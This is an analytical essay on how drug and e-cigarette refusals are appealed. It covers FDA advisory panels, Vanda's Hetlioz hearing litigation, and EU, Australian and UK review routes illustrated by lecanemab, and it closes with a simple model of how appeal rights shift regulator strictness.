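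Advisory panels can be independent of a regulator's reviewers and still have conflicts of interest, which worries critics. A July 2026 panel gave them more reason to worry when it narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

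Selective use of panels is a more serious problem for appeals. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reported that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. Some of this decline may be sensible, since an easy approval doesn't need a public debate. But an agency that doesn't want outside criticism of a refusal can usually choose not to convene a panel. Studies of panel votes can't detect this, because they include only the products that the FDA chose to send to a panel.

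Panels also take time and money. A company has to prepare for a public examination, and during an appeal it may wait months for a place on the agenda.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held seven panels in 2025, all before the autumn, and disagreed with three, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that panels had opposed and rejected one that a panel had supported. By the same count, the agency averaged 12 meetings a year from 2021 to 2024 and disagreed with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. The rate rose to 43% in 2025, but with only seven meetings, a single decision changes it by 14 percentage points.

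In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would like to stop using advisory panels for individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said, as quoted in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He called the meetings redundant and a lot of work for companies and the FDA. Critics replied that dropping them would shield the agency's decisions from public scrutiny. Tidmarsh appeared to back away from this position in a later interview and resigned in November, but BioSpace reported that Jefferies had seen no new panels since August.

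The FDA also tried what it called expert panels, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. According to RAPS's summary of a paper by Daval and Kesselheim, these differed from advisory committees in that participants gave short individual presentations and did not discuss questions from the FDA, and the agency did not screen them for conflicts of interest beforehand. This format would be of little use in a disputed refusal because it does not produce an answer to the point in dispute.

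Panels on individual products returned in 2026, with at least three in June and July. The FDA had already turned away all three products. Two were from Replimune and Capricor, and the third was a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year. The panel supported the vaccine unanimously (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). These panels worked much like an appeal stage, although no company had a right to one.

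The FDA's public position has changed too. In September 2026 it called advisory committees a "cornerstone" of its regulatory process and began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies (FDA, 2026).

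## When do courts overturn a refusal?

Courts overturn refusals when the regulator has skipped a required step or failed to address serious evidence, and hardly ever because the judges read the science differently. A drug company must also take several more steps before it can go to court. Neither a complete response letter nor a lost internal appeal counts as a final decision, so the company must first get the FDA to issue a formal order refusing the drug.

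### From the refusal letter to a judge

The company first requests an opportunity for a hearing. The FDA must then either approve the drug or publish a notice proposing to refuse approval. One such notice, *Proposal To Refuse To Approve a New Drug Application Supplement for HETLIOZ* (2022), gave Vanda Pharmaceuticals 30 days to request a hearing and 60 days to submit the evidence justifying one. Vanda had to answer every deficiency the FDA listed, and would have lost the hearing if it had missed the deadline to request one.

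The hearing resembles a trial. Witnesses testify before an administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch and issues an initial decision. The losing side can appeal to the FDA commissioner. But the FDA has to hold a hearing only if the company shows a "genuine and substantial issue of fact". Otherwise the agency can refuse the drug based on written submissions alone, which lawyers call summary judgment.

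Unlike an internal appeal, a hearing request can include new material. Vanda supported its request with five expert declarations answering the FDA's objections, and later won in court because of them.

After the final order, the applicant has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. The judges work from the FDA's record and hear no witnesses. They will not consider an objection that the applicant failed to raise with the agency first, unless the applicant had a good reason.

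The drug law gives the FDA 180 days from receiving an application to approve it or offer a hearing. In practice the agency takes longer, sends a complete response letter first, and treats the deadline as suspended until the company responds. In its *Vanda PDUFA Complaint* (2024), Vanda Pharmaceuticals argues that this practice makes the deadline "a nullity", and quotes a federal district court's finding in January 2024 that the FDA's regulations "conflict with the tighter statutory requirements". Strict enforcement might not help most companies, because an agency with only 180 days might refuse applications that it would have approved after ten months.

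### Why the FDA can refuse without a hearing

After the 1962 amendments, the FDA had to re-examine thousands of drugs it had approved on safety grounds alone. One was Lutrexin, made by Hynson, Westcott & Dunning. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing, although the law required "due notice and opportunity for hearing".

The Supreme Court upheld the FDA's summary procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). It reasoned that an agency may turn a broad legal standard into specific rules and deny a hearing to companies whose evidence plainly fails to meet them. The Court thought Congress could not have wanted a hearing when a company's own papers showed that it would lose. It also reasoned that the FDA could not have cleared ineffective drugs from the market if it had to hold hearings, including many pointless ones, for every drug whose effectiveness it questioned.

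Hynson nevertheless won a hearing because its evidence was good enough to require one, according to *Cooper Laboratories v. FDA*, a later ruling published by Justia. The FDA can therefore refuse a hearing when an application is hopeless, and courts can check whether it really is.

Judges check a refusal more closely when it rests on a general standard than when it rests on a precise rule. If a regulation says precisely what a trial must include and the company's trial lacks it, judges defer heavily to the FDA. If the FDA relies on a general standard, such as "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, it must show that the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient". That test comes from *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* (on OpenJurist), a 1979 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to US agencies.

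Hynson's practical argument is weaker for new drugs because they stay off the market during a hearing. Lutrexin was already on sale, so a slow hearing would have left patients taking a drug that might not work. But pointless hearings waste the FDA's time either way, and the D.C. Circuit relied on this when it extended Hynson to new applications in 2025.

Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) describes the FDA's denial of hearings as routine. Vanda says the agency went more than 40 years without holding a formal hearing on a drug it had declined to approve.

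### Vanda and the jet lag drug

The FDA approved Hetlioz, Vanda's brand of tasimelteon, in 2014 for a rare sleep disorder. In October 2018 Vanda applied to sell it for jet lag as well. The FDA refused in August 2019 and asked for at least one more trial.

| Step | Date | Years since refusal |
|---|---|---:|
| FDA sends the complete response letter | August 2019 | 0 |
| FDA denies the first internal appeal | August 2020 | 1.0 |
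| FDA denies the second internal appeal | October 2020 | 1.2 |
| Vanda requests an opportunity for a hearing | July 2022 | 2.9 |
| FDA publishes its notice | October 2022 | 3.2 |
| District court orders the FDA to decide or hold a hearing | January 2024 | 4.4 |
| FDA issues a final refusal without a hearing | February 2024 | 4.5 |
| D.C. Circuit sets that refusal aside | August 2025 | 6.0 |
| FDA reviews the application again and refuses | January 2026 | 6.4 |
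| FDA grants a hearing | March 2026 | 6.5 |
| Hearing due | December 2026 | 7.3 |

Vanda caused some of this delay by waiting 20 months after losing its second internal appeal before asking for an opportunity for a hearing. The FDA caused more, taking seven months to decide the first internal appeal and then going more than a year without granting or denying Vanda's formal hearing request. The application had been pending for "almost 2,000 days" by the time the district court intervened, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA*.

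The scientific dispute was about what counts as treating jet lag. The FDA said a drug had to improve both disturbed sleep and functioning the next day. Vanda's trials mainly measured sleep, using recordings of brain activity. Participants also rated how sleepy or alert they felt on two standard scales. The FDA objected that feeling less sleepy is not the same as functioning better, and that Vanda had "assumed" a link.

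In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit found this account of the evidence inaccurate. Two of Vanda's experts had explained at length, citing studies, why scores on the scales track daytime functioning. The FDA's answers to those studies were weak. It dismissed two of the studies because the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese, and it suggested, without support, that people in Vanda's trials might not understand that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert".

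The FDA's statistical objection was stronger. Vanda had not specified in advance how it would analyse some of its secondary results, which makes false positives more likely. The court accepted that this might have been enough to refuse a hearing if the FDA had explained it fully and Vanda had not answered. But another of Vanda's experts had combined the three main trials and argued that the risk was negligible, and the FDA's final decision did not directly address that analysis. This left what the court called a "battle of experts", which a hearing is meant to resolve.

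During the first internal appeal, Vanda asked for an advisory committee of outside experts, but the FDA official deciding the appeal declined because he saw no scientific question suitable for one. Vanda had not yet submitted its expert declarations, so the disagreement may have looked less evenly balanced then. Still, a one-day panel in 2020 would have tested much the same evidence six years before the hearing.

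Vanda lost every other argument that the court decided. The judges held that the law doesn't guarantee a hearing to every refused applicant. They accepted the FDA's two-part definition of jet lag, which came from the standard diagnostic manual. After the complete response letter, Vanda had also offered to accept approval for jet lag insomnia alone, but the court let the FDA reject that offer as too late. The lesson for other companies is to propose a narrower use before the refusal, even if reviewers have hinted that they won't like it.

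### Since the ruling

The court sent the case back to the FDA without approving the application. Vanda and the agency then agreed to pause the court-ordered proceedings while the FDA reviewed the application again, with a deadline of January 7, 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice*. The FDA refused again. According to Vanda, as reported in Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing*, the agency now objected that the trials were not "sufficiently analogous to actual jet travel".

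The FDA had made a similar objection in its 2024 decision, complaining that two of the three main trials took place in a laboratory, where nobody crossed a time zone. The D.C. Circuit said in a footnote that this complaint also raised a factual dispute, so the FDA could keep its view but could not use it to avoid a hearing.

The commissioner's office granted the hearing in a letter dated March 2, 2026, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Hearing to Review Expanded Jet Lag Treatment Refusal* (2026) reported. The FDA's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request* (2026) set a preliminary conference for July 20. In August, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) said it expected five days of testimony in December. If Vanda loses, it can appeal to the commissioner and then return to the D.C. Circuit.

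Vanda is also challenging who at the FDA may make such decisions. It argued in 2025 that the official who signed the final refusal lacked the constitutional authority to do so, but the D.C. Circuit would not consider the argument because Vanda had not raised it with the agency. In Vanda's newer case on the FDA's review structure, the judge said he probably had jurisdiction but wondered whether a recent Supreme Court decision would defeat the claim, according to Law360's *Judge Says Vanda-FDA Appointments Fight Likely Ripe*.

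### A million refused e-cigarettes

Few drug refusals reach a court, but many e-cigarette refusals have. Under a 2009 law, a company can't sell a new tobacco product until the FDA finds that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA extended the rule to e-cigarettes in 2016 but let products already on the market stay there while their makers applied. By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied for millions of products. In 2021 the agency refused about a million flavoured ones, mostly because their makers had no strong study showing that the flavours helped adult smokers quit or cut down more than tobacco-flavoured products did. The FDA thought such evidence was necessary to outweigh the attraction of sweet flavours to children.

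These refusals worked more like restriction orders, because they required companies to stop selling products they were already selling, so a stay was valuable. In October 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, granted a stay to Triton Distribution, a maker of flavoured liquids.

The appeals courts disagreed over whether the FDA had changed its requirements after companies applied. The agency had suggested in earlier guidance that applicants might not need long-term studies, and had said that marketing plans for keeping products away from children were critical. It then refused applications for lacking substantial studies, and did not read the marketing plans, to save time. The Fifth Circuit called this a "surprise switcheroo", as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* recounts, and threw out the refusals. Most other appeals courts found that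 the FDA had never promised to accept weaker evidence, and that reading the marketing plans would have made no difference. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed about the marketing plans in 2022 and sent several refusals back.

The Supreme Court sided mostly with the FDA in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Under the rule at issue, an agency may change its position if it acknowledges and explains the change and takes account of people who relied on the old position. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the justices found no change in how the FDA treated scientific evidence, device types or comparisons between e-cigarette flavours. The FDA's guidance was too vague and heavily qualified to commit the agency to anything.

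The FDA did not dispute, however, that it had changed course on the marketing plans. It argued only that the error was harmless. The justices held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test to reject that argument and told it to reconsider the argument. SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) gives the vote as 9–0.

Companies have to design expensive studies around a regulator's guidance, and Wages and White Lion gives them little protection if that guidance is vague and the regulator later asks for more. The Court also did not settle whether a company can ever hold an agency to guidance that is officially non-binding. A regulator that wants to stay flexible therefore has a reason to write vague guidance. Under Hynson, though, the FDA benefits from writing precise regulations, because they make it easier to refuse a hearing. Applicants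 would be better off with precise rules in both cases, because they would at least know what to prove.

### Who may sue

US tobacco law lets "any person adversely affected" challenge the refusal of an e-cigarette in court. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that this includes shops that would have sold the product.

The ruling matters mainly because it lets manufacturers choose their court. R.J. Reynolds Vapor is based in North Carolina, where the local appeals court had sided with the FDA over e-cigarettes, so it filed in the Fifth Circuit with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association. The FDA argued late in the case that every petitioner must have its own connection to the court, but the justices did not decide that question.

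Drug law is narrower, because only the applicant can appeal a refusal. A pharmacy or patient who wants the drug can't. Challenging an approval is even harder. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the FDA's decisions had not injured the doctors themselves. The tobacco provision covers refusals but not authorisations, so the Reynolds ruling let more people challenge refusals but did not help those who think the FDA is too lenient.

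### What judges defer to

Judges defer to regulators most on science. The D.C. Circuit gives "a high level of deference" to the FDA's analysis of evidence, and in 2020 it upheld the agency's decision to refuse an opioid painkiller without holding a hearing. In December 2024, eight months before the jet lag decision, it also ruled against Vanda, which had wanted faster review for a stomach drug. The court found that the FDA had considered all the available evidence before refusing. The Supreme Court declined to hear Vanda's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Review of FDA Denial of Vanda Stomach Drug*, 2025). The two cases involved different legal standards, but they suggest that an agency can protect a refusal in court by answering the applicant's best evidence point by point.

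Courts are less forgiving about procedure. In 2024, the district court focused on the FDA's failure to either decide or hold a hearing, not on whether Hetlioz worked for jet lag. The same strictness can also hurt companies. Vanda lost two arguments because it raised them too late.

A company that complains of inconsistent treatment succeeds only if the cases it compares match. Vanda pointed to other sleep drugs that the FDA had approved without proof of better daytime functioning. The court replied that the diagnostic manual lists impaired functioning as an essential feature of jet lag, and that Vanda had not shown the same for the disorders those drugs treat. Companies usually know less than the FDA about how it treated their competitors, so good comparisons are hard to find.

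Judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Loper Bright has probably had a limited effect on drug refusals. Most depend on whether the evidence is good enough, and the ruling did not alter the deference that courts give to findings of fact. Congress can also still leave a judgement to an agency, and the Court mentioned words like "appropriate", which the tobacco law uses, as a way of doing so. In the jet lag case, the D.C. Circuit decided for itself whether the drug law guarantees a hearing, and agreed with the FDA. Loper Bright is likely to matter more to a new regulator, whose statute no court has yet interpreted.

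### What a company wins

A company that wins in court usually gets a new decision from the same regulator. The D.C. Circuit said its function is "not to choose among expert opinions", and it did not say whether Hetlioz treats jet lag. The EU courts likewise can annul a refusal but can't authorise a medicine.

Courts occasionally overturn a refusal. In 2013 a federal judge in New York ordered the FDA to allow sales of emergency contraception without a prescription or an age limit. But the FDA's own scientists had supported wider access and the health secretary had overruled them, so the judge could order the result without making a scientific judgement of his own. A company can't expect the same outcome if the regulator's reviewers doubt its evidence.

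Even a new decision may come too late to be worth much. Vanda's Hetlioz sales fell 42% in the first half of 2026, to $21.5 million, though partly because about $7 million of orders arrived just after the period ended. Vanda could keep fighting because it sells other drugs, and it is unusually willing to sue. FDA Law Blog's *Vanda Lay Litigation Industries, Inc* (2024) lists its many cases against the agency, including several over access to records.

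A court victory gives a company leverage. The agreement after the 2025 ruling covered the jet lag application and several of Vanda's other disputes with the FDA. The FDA's promise to act quickly on those other disputes may have helped Vanda more than the remand did.

The FDA has asked Congress to change the law that Vanda used. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget*, the agency wants to drop the 180-day deadline and replace hearings with appeals modelled on its expedited procedures for accelerated approval. The FDA uses those procedures to withdraw drugs whose makers have failed to confirm their benefit, and they offer a meeting and a written appeal to a senior official. Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) objected in April that the change would replace a right it had just spent years enforcing with a "weaker,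 internal streamlined appeal".

The FDA can reasonably argue that a five-day trial is a slow way to settle a question about sleepiness scales, and most refused companies would probably prefer a quick written appeal to a hearing that almost nobody gets. But refused companies already have an internal appeal, and Vanda lost it twice. The FDA gave Vanda's evidence a hearing only because the statute provided for one and a court could enforce it.

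## How do other drug regulators reconsider their refusals?

Vanda waited more than six years for the FDA to grant a hearing on its evidence. In the European Union, a company that receives a negative opinion is entitled to a second assessment, which takes about four months. In Australia, a company can take its case to an independent tribunal, and in the UK, a company is heard before the regulator refuses its application.

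### Re-examination in Europe

For most new medicines in the EU, a European Medicines Agency (EMA) committee of experts nominated by the member states assesses the application and adopts an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the binding decision and nearly always follows the opinion. Before the Commission decides, a company that disagrees with a negative opinion can ask the EMA for a re-examination, which is a second review of that opinion.

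The company has 15 days from receiving the opinion to request a re-examination, and 60 days from the same date to send its detailed grounds. The committee then has 60 days to adopt a final opinion. EMA's *Procedural advice on the re-examination of CHMP opinions* (2009), now out of date, gives a rough timetable for those 60 days. The lead assessors circulate their reports around day 30, other members comment by about day 40, and a joint report follows around day 45. The company can then address the committee in person before the committee adopts its opinion by day 60. Unlike the FDA in an appeal, the EMA can't restart this clock.

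One or two committee members, known as rapporteurs, lead each assessment with their own teams, and the committee must appoint different rapporteurs for a re-examination. The rest of the committee stays the same, so most of the people who vote on the final opinion also voted on the first.

A re-examination can cover only the points the company raises and use only the scientific data the committee had when it adopted the first opinion. The FDA has a similar rule for appeals but also excludes new analyses of old data. The European rule restricts only data, and companies have used re-examination to propose a narrower use for their drug. Vanda lacked this valuable option once the FDA had refused its jet lag application.

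The company can also ask the committee to consult a scientific advisory group, a panel of outside experts in a field such as neurology. Under the 2009 advice, the committee always agrees, while the FDA may turn down such a request, as it did with Vanda. The committee still writes the group's questions, chooses any additional experts and decides whether the company may present its case to the group. The group reports around day 50, which leaves the committee about ten days to consider its advice.

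The EMA sends the final opinion to the Commission, which can return it with questions but rarely departs from it. If the company drops its request, the original negative opinion becomes final.

### How often re-examination works

The published figures are patchy. Pink Sheet's *Zero Success For Companies Appealing Negative CHMP Opinions In EU Last Year* reported that all five new-drug appeals the EMA completed in one year, apparently 2017, failed. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the committee adopted negative opinions on seven medicines that year. It later reversed at least one, on Rezurock, which treats a disease in which donor cells attack the recipient's organs after a transplant.

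These numbers are too small to show whether European companies succeed more often than companies that appealed to the FDA's drug centre, which granted 16% of appeals from 2003 to 2014. The two groups also differ, because a European company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw its application before the vote, and many do. The companies that don't withdraw may have unusually strong cases, or may have nothing left to lose.

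### What the new EU law changes

The EU has replaced its main pharmaceutical laws. The new regulation appeared in the Official Journal on December 3, 2026, and most of its provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Negotiators had settled the text by March, when DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, described the content as final.

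The agreed text barely changes re-examination. A company will have 12 days instead of 15 to request it. The company will still have 60 days to send its grounds, the committee will still have 60 days to respond, and the ban on new data remains.

Another change could matter more to companies with weak applications. During the first 90 days of an assessment, the committee will be able to decide that the data are too poor or too immature to assess. It must list the deficiencies in writing, and the EMA must give the company time to fix them. If the company doesn't fix them, the EMA will end the assessment and treat the application as withdrawn. The company would then have no negative opinion, and so apparently nothing to re-examine, even though its drug would remain unapproved, just as after a refusal.

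An early exit may still be worthwhile, because a company that learns of a serious gap after three months can start filling it sooner, and the committee avoids months of work on a hopeless application. But whether data are "mature" enough is a scientific judgement that companies will sometimes dispute. An early exit therefore needs some review of its own, or a regulator could use it to avoid the appeal that follows a refusal.

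### How an expert group undid a refusal

After the Commission refuses a medicine, the company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges review only whether the decision was lawful, so they leave the weighing of trial results to the EMA.

The French company D&A Pharma used this route for Hopveus, a form of sodium oxybate for alcohol dependence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, after a negative opinion the company requested a re-examination, proposed a revised use and asked the committee to consult the EMA's standing advisory group on psychiatry. The EMA assembled an ad hoc group of experts instead. The second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused the drug in July 2020. D&A Pharma sued, arguing among other things that some of the experts were not impartial.

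The General Court dismissed the case in 2022, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024 and annulled the refusal. According to Lexis+'s *Court of Justice finds that scientific experts’ conflicts of interest meant refusal*, the court found that some of the experts had conflicts of interest. Experts who had advised the makers of potential rival products, or led trials for them, could not be relied on to be impartial about Hopveus. D&A Pharma did not have to prove that any expert had actually been biased, which would have been very hard.

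The EMA had also breached its own procedural guidelines, as Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Clarifies Impartiality Requirements for Experts Consulted* (2024) notes. The 2009 advice provides for an ad hoc group only in fields without a standing group, and psychiatry had one. Unlike the FDA's guidance on e-cigarettes, the EMA's promise was specific enough for a court to enforce.

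The judgment did not decide whether Hopveus works. It took more than three and a half years and sent the company back to the regulator without an authorisation. Still, it shows that consulting an expert group can make a refusal easier to overturn. The EMA could have refused Hopveus on the committee's assessment alone, but once it relied on outside experts, it had to choose them properly.

A strict rule on conflicts of interest also has a drawback. Lexis+ warns of difficulties in rare diseases, where there are few qualified experts and most have worked for drug companies. A regulator may then have to choose between experts with ties to industry and experts who know less about the disease. The FDA's waivers offer a way around this, provided the agency discloses them.

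The ruling almost at once affected another drug, lecanemab, an Alzheimer's treatment from Eisai and Biogen. The EMA's neurology group had met to discuss it on March 11, 2024, three days before the judgment. The EMA annulled the group's advice because of concerns about conflicts of interest, which delayed the decision on the drug, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

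### Lecanemab in Europe

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brain. In its main trial of about 1,800 participants, it slowed patients' decline slightly. After 18 months, patients taking the drug had declined 0.45 points less than those taking a placebo, on a scale from 0 to 18.

The drug can also make the brain swell or bleed. Most cases show up only on scans, but a few are fatal. The risk depends heavily on a gene called ApoE4, which also raises the risk of Alzheimer's. In the main trial, swelling occurred in 5.4% of patients taking lecanemab who had no copy of the gene, 10.9% of those with one copy and 32.6% of those with two, according to the Australian regulator's assessment report, TGA (2025).

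Eisai applied for approval of its drug to treat adults with early Alzheimer's disease, whatever their genes. The EMA's committee recommended refusal on July 25, 2024, but reversed its opinion on November 14 (EMA, 2024). It now supported the drug only for people with one or no copies of the ApoE4 gene variant. *Eisai wins on appeal* (Moran, 2024) reports that the file for the re-examination no longer included data on 274 patients with two copies. The committee also excluded people taking anticoagulants and required a safety study after approval (Alzheimer Europe, 2024).

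So the main change was to the patient group. Eisai did not run another trial, and the rules would not have let it introduce one. Once the patients at greatest risk were excluded, the committee judged that the benefits outweighed the harms for the rest. The genetic data were already in the file in July, so Eisai could in principle have proposed the narrower group before the first vote and avoided the re-examination.

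In January 2025, after the reversal, Eisai and Biogen announced that the Commission had asked the committee to consider new safety information. The committee reaffirmed its opinion on February 28, according to Alzheimer Europe's *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission* (2025), and the Commission authorised the drug that April. Eisai could not have added new evidence during the re-examination, but the Commission could ask the committee to consider some afterwards. This makes some sense, because a regulator can hardly ignore a new safety concern, but it means that the ban on new evidence restricts the company more than the authorities.

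### Lecanemab in Australia

Australia's medicines regulator is the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). One official, known as the delegate, decides each application and can consult the Advisory Committee on Medicines, a panel of outside experts. According to the TGA, the delegate at first thought lecanemab's benefits and risks were "finely balanced" but favourable overall. The committee's advice against approval in June 2024 changed the result.

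The dispute was over whether patients would notice the benefit. The committee compared the 0.45-point difference with a published estimate of the smallest change that matters to a patient: 0.98 points for people with mild cognitive impairment and 1.63 for those with mild dementia. Eisai replied by citing an expert task force that had warned against using such thresholds to judge the average difference between two groups in a trial. Eisai also pointed out that patients on lecanemab took about five months longer to reach the same level of decline.

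Eisai's objection has some merit. A small average difference can hide a large benefit for some patients, and a threshold for change in one person is poorly suited to judging a group average. But the objection did not address the committee's other concern, that it was unclear whether the benefit would grow, shrink or stay the same after 18 months, and what the long-term effects of the swelling and bleeding would be. The committee looked at further data from Eisai in August and repeated its advice. The delegate found the committee more persuasive than Eisai, and the TGA refused the drug in October.

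A company whose drug the TGA refuses has 90 days to request an internal review, which takes up to 60 days, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Eisai and Biogen Seek Reconsideration of Lecanemab Registration Decision in Australia*. A different official, acting for the health minister, reconsiders the merits and can replace the decision. Eisai requested a review of the lecanemab refusal in December 2024 and proposed several alternative patient groups during the review.

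The reviewing official viewed lecanemab more favourably but still refused it in February 2025. The official accepted that it worked in people with one copy of ApoE4 or none, but considered it safe enough only for those with none. For people with two copies, the official found that neither safety nor effectiveness had been established. In a subgroup analysis of the main trial, these patients did slightly better on placebo, though the subgroup was small.

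Narrowing the group explains part of this shift, because it removed the patients who seemed to gain least and suffered most. But the reviewer must also have thought that a modest slowing of decline was worth having, which the first delegate, after hearing from the committee, had not.

The TGA would have approved lecanemab for people without the gene, but Eisai would not accept that restriction. Pharmaphorum's *Australia stands firm on 'no' to Alzheimer's drug Leqembi* reported that Eisai's chief clinical officer, Lynn Kramer, called the narrower approval "not patient-centric" and argued that people with one copy had a similar balance of benefit and risk. Eisai's refusal kept the drug off the market for everyone, so Australians without the gene waited about seven more months for a treatment that the regulator already considered safe and effective for them. A company's appeal often helps patients,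 but here the interests of two groups of patients differed, and only the company could choose between them.

### The tribunal that did not have to decide

After an internal review, an Australian company can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reviews many kinds of government decisions. The tribunal reviews the decision on its merits and can consider material the original official never saw.

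Eisai applied to the tribunal on March 26, 2025. During the tribunal's dispute resolution process, Eisai gave the TGA revised prescribing information and new plans for managing the risk to patients with one copy of the ApoE4 gene. According to the TGA, one proposal was a review at 18 months to check whether a patient's disease had progressed past the stage the drug is suitable for. The TGA decided these measures met its remaining concerns. On September 11 the tribunal sent the case back with both sides' consent, and later that month the TGA approved lecanemab for people with one copy of the gene or none.

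The tribunal therefore never ruled on the science. The main change between February and September was to the safeguards around the drug, and the TGA's judgement about patients with one copy changed with them. The prospect of a hearing may have made both sides more willing to compromise, because the TGA would have had to defend its decision before someone who could replace that decision, and Eisai risked another refusal. But the TGA attributes the approval to the new safeguards, and one settled case can't show whether it would have accepted them without the tribunal.

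Settling also deprives later applicants of a reasoned ruling. The agreement helped Eisai and its patients but left unresolved how large a benefit an Alzheimer's drug needs to show.

### The UK's hearing before refusal

In the UK, a company can make its case earlier, before the regulator decides. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) must consult an expert body, usually the Commission on Human Medicines, before it can refuse a new medicine over its safety, quality or effectiveness. If the commission is inclined to advise against approval, the company can respond in writing or in person before the advice becomes final. A company that still faces refusal can ask for a review by people the MHRA appoints, and can challenge the legality of the final decision in the High Court.

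Hearing the company before the final decision helps because officials find it easier to revise a provisional view than to admit that a published decision was wrong. It also clears up simple misunderstandings with little effort. The weakness is that the commission hears objections to its own provisional advice, whereas Europe changes the lead assessors and Australia changes the official who decides.

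Lecanemab did not go through the UK's procedure for contested refusals, because the MHRA approved it in August 2024 for people with one copy of ApoE4 or none. On review, the EMA's committee accepted the drug for the same group that November, and the TGA did so in September 2025. The FDA had approved it in 2023 without excluding people with two copies, though with a prominent warning about their higher risk.

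### The designs compared

| Route | Who decides | New evidence allowed | Time limit for the review | Power to substitute a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA internal appeal | A more senior FDA official | No, and the company can't add new analyses | 30-day goal, which can restart | Yes, though the company may have to resubmit |
| EMA re-examination | The same committee with new lead assessors | No new data | 60 days from receiving the grounds | It can replace its opinion, but the Commission makes the decision |
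| EU courts | Judges | Generally no | None | No, they can only annul |
| Australian internal review | A different official acting for the minister | Lecanemab's reviewer considered new proposals | 60 days | Yes |
| Australian tribunal | An independent tribunal | Yes | No fixed limit | Yes |
| UK hearing before refusal | The MHRA, after expert advice | The company can answer the objections | No single limit for the whole process | The commission can change its advice before the MHRA decides |

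## Why might a right of appeal change how strict a regulator is?

Officials know in advance that a company can appeal a refusal, and this may affect how much evidence they demand before approving a product. Economists have mostly studied this effect in courts, police forces and utility regulators, but their reasoning applies fairly well to product approval. Simple arithmetic helps show when a right of appeal makes a regulator more lenient and when it makes it stricter. The figures used here are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

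### The first decision

Suppose a regulator has studied a product and thinks it is unsafe with probability p. A wrongful approval costs H, the harm that the product does. A wrongful refusal costs B, the benefit that people miss. Approving the product therefore has an expected cost of pH, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Approval is the better choice when pH is less than (1 − p)B, which is the same as:

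p < B/(B + H)

A regulator with a lower threshold is stricter. If a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (B = 1 and H = 9), the threshold is 10%. With these values, the regulator will correctly refuse a product that is 88% likely to be safe, because the 12% chance that it is unsafe is above the threshold.

A right of appeal makes refusing more costly for officials. They have to defend the decision, their superiors may criticise it, and their other work has to wait. Let k be the expected cost, meaning the cost of an appeal multiplied by the chance that the company brings one. The threshold becomes:

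p < (B + k)/(B + H)

With k = 0.5, the risk cutoff for approval rises from 10% to 15%, so the regulator now approves products in that range that it used to refuse. If there are 100 of them, spread evenly across the range, on average 87.5 will be safe and 12.5 unsafe. Society gains 87.5 from the safe ones and loses 112.5 from the unsafe ones, so it is worse off by 25.

This assumes that the original threshold was right. Officials may be too cautious, because the public blames them more for approving a harmful drug than for withholding a useful one. Suppose a wrongful approval does society about 5.7 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, but officials act as if it did nine times as much. The right threshold is then 15%, and the prospect of an appeal moves officials to exactly that threshold.

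It is hard to say which of these descriptions fits medicines, because estimates of the harm from each kind of error are so uncertain. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give an example of each. An FDA epidemiologist linked the painkiller Vioxx to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Critics of the FDA blamed the late US arrival of the heart drug alprenolol for more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting note that this estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method.

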